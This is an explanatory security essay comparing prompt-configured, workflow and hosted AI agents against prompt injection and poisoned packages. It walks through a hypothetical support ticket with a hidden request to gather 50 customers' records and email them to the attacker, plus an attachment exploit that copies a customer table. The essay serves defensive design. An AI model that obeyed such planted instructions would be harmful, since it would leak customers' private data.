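There is still a good case that an agent is safer when the customer writes less of it. The other parts still exist, but someone better equipped looks after them. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports nearly 47,000 downloads of the poisoned LiteLLM package during the attack in March 2026. It says the package was available for three hours, while LiteLLM's own account says 40 minutes. Dozens of agent frameworks, including CrewAI, use LiteLLM, so a team building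 a hosted agent during the attack could have installed the malware without ever choosing the package, whereas a team that only edits a prompt doesn't install any packages.

This reply supports the narrower conclusion that a company with nobody to maintain a container image is safer from neglected or poisoned packages if it uses a prompt-configured agent. The provider depends on libraries too, and a bad one could affect all its customers at once, but the provider has staff to watch for this. The reply doesn't apply to prompt injection. Injection still causes most agent security failures in production, according to a Help Net Security article based on a 2026 report by OWASP, an open-source community that publishes security guidance.

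### The workflow and the fixed next step

The argument for workflows is about control flow:

1. A planted instruction does harm by making the system take a step that nobody planned.
2. In a workflow, the file decides which step comes next.
3. Therefore, a planted instruction can't do harm in a workflow.

The support router showed two gaps in this argument. Models still choose the tool calls inside each agent, and their output can decide which branch runs. A careful designer could close both gaps by giving each agent a single tool call and choosing branches using only facts from the payment system.

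Even then the argument would fail, because an attacker often doesn't need a new step. Suppose the support workflow always ends by emailing an answer to the customer who sent the ticket, and that customer is the attacker. If a planted sentence leads the billing agent to include other customers' details in the answer, the workflow emails those details to the attacker. Every step runs in the planned order, so a log of the steps would look normal.

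The best argument for fixed steps is that they let developers limit what each step can use. A developer article on DZone gives every agent in a chain its own identity and list of permitted actions. The sample code checks the list before each action and raises an error if the action isn't on it. A hijacked refund agent therefore can't use actions reserved for the fraud-checking agent.

The protection in this design comes from the permissions, not from the order of the steps. A workflow loses it if the agents share one powerful account, and a company can get it without a workflow by deploying several hosted agents with separate accounts. But a workflow file makes it easier to plan how to divide the permissions, because it already lists the steps and a reviewer can ask what each one needs to read or change. If the agents have narrow permissions, a fixed route also keeps some tickets from reaching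 the refund tool at all.

### The hosted agent and the separate machine

Hosted agents have the newest argument in their favour, since it depends on the design that Microsoft introduced in April 2026:

1. An attacker who hijacks an agent does the damage inside the machine where the agent runs.
2. Every session of a hosted agent has its own virtual machine.
3. Therefore, the damage can't spread beyond one session.

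The claim about virtual machines is true of Foundry if the company assigns sessions to the right people, but not of every place where a company might run a container.

An agent can do damage outside the machine it runs on. Its tools act on the payment system and the customer database, and code inside the machine can send data out. Anthropic warns customers who run agents' tools in their own sandboxes that a hijacked tool can reach any outside host unless the customer limits outgoing traffic through their own network and firewall rules.

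The best reply is that the virtual machine doesn't prevent the theft of files, but it limits the theft to one session's files instead of those of everyone who shares a container. Microsoft's example of customers A and B supports this.

That is a good reason to prefer separate machines to a shared container, but it doesn't show that hosted agents are safer than prompt-configured ones. According to Microsoft's description, a request to a prompt agent doesn't pass through a virtual machine of this kind. It goes to the service that calls the tools, and the customer has supplied no code to contain. The hosted agent's virtual machine mostly offsets the risk of running the customer's code. Prompt-configured agents that run code also get a sandbox.

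### One malicious ticket at three support desks

A stranger sends a ticket about a double charge, with a hidden request to collect the records of 50 other customers and email them to the stranger. The company wants its agent to answer customers, so all three versions of the support desk can send email. Each team has made the design choices that are easiest in its form.

- The prompt-configured desk uses ready-made connectors. The lookup tool searches the whole customer table with the head of support's stored credentials, and the model chooses who receives an email.
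- In the workflow desk, a triage agent labels the ticket and passes it to a billing agent that can look up any customer. The last step emails the billing agent's answer to the address on the ticket. Refunds need a manager's approval, but answers don't.
- The hosted desk has a Python function that takes the sender's customer number from the ticket system and fetches only that record. Another function sends answers only to the address on the ticket. However, the program's account can read the whole table, and nobody has restricted the container's network access.

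A filter could stop the attack before a model reads the ticket. According to Microsoft, Foundry's content filters cover instructions planted in outside content. Microsoft maintains the filters, and the customer has to make sure they block what they detect. At the hosted desk, the program fetches the ticket itself, so the developer also has to make sure a filter checks it.

If the ticket gets past the filter, the model may still ignore the hidden request. The model's developer trains it to resist such requests, and the customer chooses the model. Kuang and colleagues' experiment showed that this choice matters a great deal. In the workflow desk, the attacker gets a second chance if the agents share a conversation. The customer could have prevented this by starting a new conversation for the billing agent.

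Suppose the model follows the stranger's instructions at all three desks. The lookup tool returns all 50 records at the prompt-configured desk, because the head of support is allowed to read them, and at the workflow desk, because the billing agent's account is too. In both cases the customer could have supplied a narrower lookup tool. At the hosted desk, the model can request 50 records, but the developer stopped the attack by writing the function to return only the stranger's own.

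The prompt-configured desk then emails the 50 records to the stranger. Restricting the email tool to the address on the ticket wouldn't have helped, because that address is the attacker's. The workflow desk sends the same records in its planned answer. A reviewer who had to approve outgoing emails could have stopped both, if the customer had set up that step and the screen showed the text. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. It also warns that an approval step for the email doesn't undo the reading of the records, which could still leave by another route.

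OpenAI suggests comparing agents by their "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing an agent can finish before someone or something else has to decide. For this ticket, that effect is the loss of 50 records at the prompt-configured and workflow desks. At the hosted desk, it is the stranger receiving only their own details.

The hosted desk does best here because of two well-written functions, but a different ticket bypasses both. Suppose the stranger adds an attachment that exploits a flaw in the library that opens it. The stranger's code runs in the container, queries the customer table with the program's account and uploads the result. The virtual machine protects other sessions' files, but the stranger can still copy the whole customer table. The customer should have updated the library, narrowed the account's permissions and restricted outgoing traffic. At the prompt-configured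 desk, the provider is responsible for any library that opens attachments.

### The same ticket with equal permissions and routes

To see what the form itself changes, suppose the company puts two small services in front of its systems and makes all three desks use them. The lookup service identifies the employee from the sign-in, finds that employee's open ticket in the ticket system, and returns only the record of the ticket's sender. The reply service emails only that sender. The agents no longer have direct access to the customer table, and the chat window doesn't load outside images.

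For every form, the customer has to set up a firewall that allows connections to the two services and the few addresses the platform needs. Microsoft requires a separate subnet for each Foundry resource and tells customers who use Azure Firewall to allow traffic to its sign-in service.

The first ticket now has the same result at all three desks. The model may follow the hidden request and try to look up 50 records, but the lookup service returns only one, and the stranger learns nothing new.

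If the company instead gives all three desks the broad lookup tool and no approval step, they all lose the records whenever the model obeys. Suppose 1,000 such tickets arrive in a year, the filter misses 10% of them, and the model obeys 2% of those it reads. About two tickets succeed, and the company loses about 100 records, whichever form the desk uses. A model that obeys half as often would reduce the loss to about 50 records, whereas the lookup service would reduce it to none. The actual loss could be higher, because the model may be more likely to obey a ticket that gets past the filter.

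The form matters when an employee handles several tickets in one chat. By the thirtieth ticket, the model's context may contain the records of 29 other customers, each of which the lookup service released correctly. If the thirtieth ticket is malicious, the model could copy those records into its answer, and the reply service would send them to the attacker. A workflow that starts afresh for each ticket avoids this, as does a hosted program that opens a new session and conversation each time. At the prompt-configured desk, the employee has to remember to start a new chat, unless the company's chat application does it automatically.

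The three desks also still differ in how an attacker might run code. With the services in place, the attachment attack on the hosted desk no longer reaches the whole table. But the attacker's code can keep running in the session whatever the model does, and it can collect the record for every ticket the employee opens. The firewall stops an ordinary upload, so the attacker would probably need to send a second ticket and have the code put the collected records in the answer. Opening a new session for each ticket would also prevent this.

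The table shows who has to apply each control. The workflow column assumes that the company runs the workflow file on its own servers, while the agents named in the file still run in Foundry. Foundry customers have had to make a similar arrangement since December 1.

| Surface | Control | Prompt-configured | Workflow | Hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the ticket | Injection filter | Provider maintains it, customer sets it to block | Provider maintains it, customer sets it to block | Customer also has to make sure it checks the ticket |
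| Order of the steps | Fixed routes and conditions | Not available in the settings | Customer, in the file | Customer, in the code |
| Harness and engine | Security updates | Provider | Provider for the agents' harness, customer for the engine | Customer |
| Libraries | Pinned versions and updates | Provider | Customer, for its own program | Customer |
| Customer records | Narrow lookup and limited account | Customer | Customer | Customer |
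| Outgoing email | Fixed recipient and approval | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Other network traffic | List of approved destinations | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Data from other tickets | Separate session and conversation for each ticket | Provider separates chats, customer has to start new ones | Customer starts a new run | Provider separates machines, customer assigns sessions |
| Definition of the agent | Few people with edit rights, and review | Customer | Customer | Customer |

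In every form, the customer is responsible for the controls in the records, email and network rows. These controls stopped the first ticket. A company that moves from a hosted agent to a prompt-configured one no longer handles updates but is still responsible for these controls.

### What published guidance says about agent types

Most published guidance groups risks by what goes wrong rather than by how the agent is built. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers, companies and other contributors. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list begins with goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and supply chain weaknesses. These categories don't distinguish between prompt-configured, workflow and hosted agents.

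A team can use the list for any form, but has to work out what each risk means for its own agent. A supply-chain weakness might be a poisoned Python package in a hosted agent, or a downloaded skill or another company's MCP server in a prompt-configured one. A team that looked only for packages would wrongly conclude that its prompt-configured agent had no supply chain.

Google sorts risks by component, such as the agent's memory, its tools and the part that displays its answers. It also states who can apply each control. It assigns user approval, limited permissions and logging of the agent's actions to what it calls model consumers, which at the support desk means the company. Google doesn't divide agents into the three forms either, but its list agrees with the table rows that are the same for all three.

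In 2026, CISA and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued guidance that defines agentic AI. According to Iternal's *CISO Field Guide* (2026), a vendor's checklist for security managers, the definition covers systems of one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the world and can make decisions and act autonomously. All three versions of the support desk fit this definition, whoever wrote the harness.

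The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, pays more attention to types of agent. Its draft guidance from April 2026 says that different types need separate threat models, which are analyses of who might attack and how. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published earlier on the association's website, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model at the bottom to the business applications at the top, and describes typical threats for several patterns. With a single agent, an attacker might change its goal. With several cooperating agents, an attacker might intercept their messages or impersonate one of them. In a hierarchy, an attacker may take over the agent at the top and use it to control the rest.

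These patterns only partly match the three forms. A prompt-configured agent is usually a single agent and a workflow usually contains several, but a hosted container can hold one agent, a team or a hierarchy. A company can therefore use Huang's patterns to find attacks that spread between agents, and the layers to find risks that depend on the form. For example, the agent framework layer includes poisoned libraries, and the deployment layer includes tampered container images.

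OpenAI starts with what an agent can access, what it can do and where it runs. It also distinguishes agents that the customer runs on its own infrastructure from those whose platform and harness a provider runs. Foundry's hosted agents fall between the two groups, because the customer supplies the harness and Microsoft supplies the machines. OpenAI allows for such mixtures and adds that the customer remains responsible for a connector on its side even when a provider's agent calls it. The company with the support desk would therefore have to protect its lookup service whichever of the three forms of agent it used.

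A company with many agents should start with what each agent can access, as OpenAI does, because access can change while the agent's form stays the same. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains write access after an update. A prompt-configured agent with such a connector could become dangerous without any change to its prompt. Once the company knows what an agent can access, separate threat models for each form help it find the engine or libraries it has to update. A prompt-configured agent that can email customer records therefore needs attention before a hosted agent that only answers questions from public manuals.
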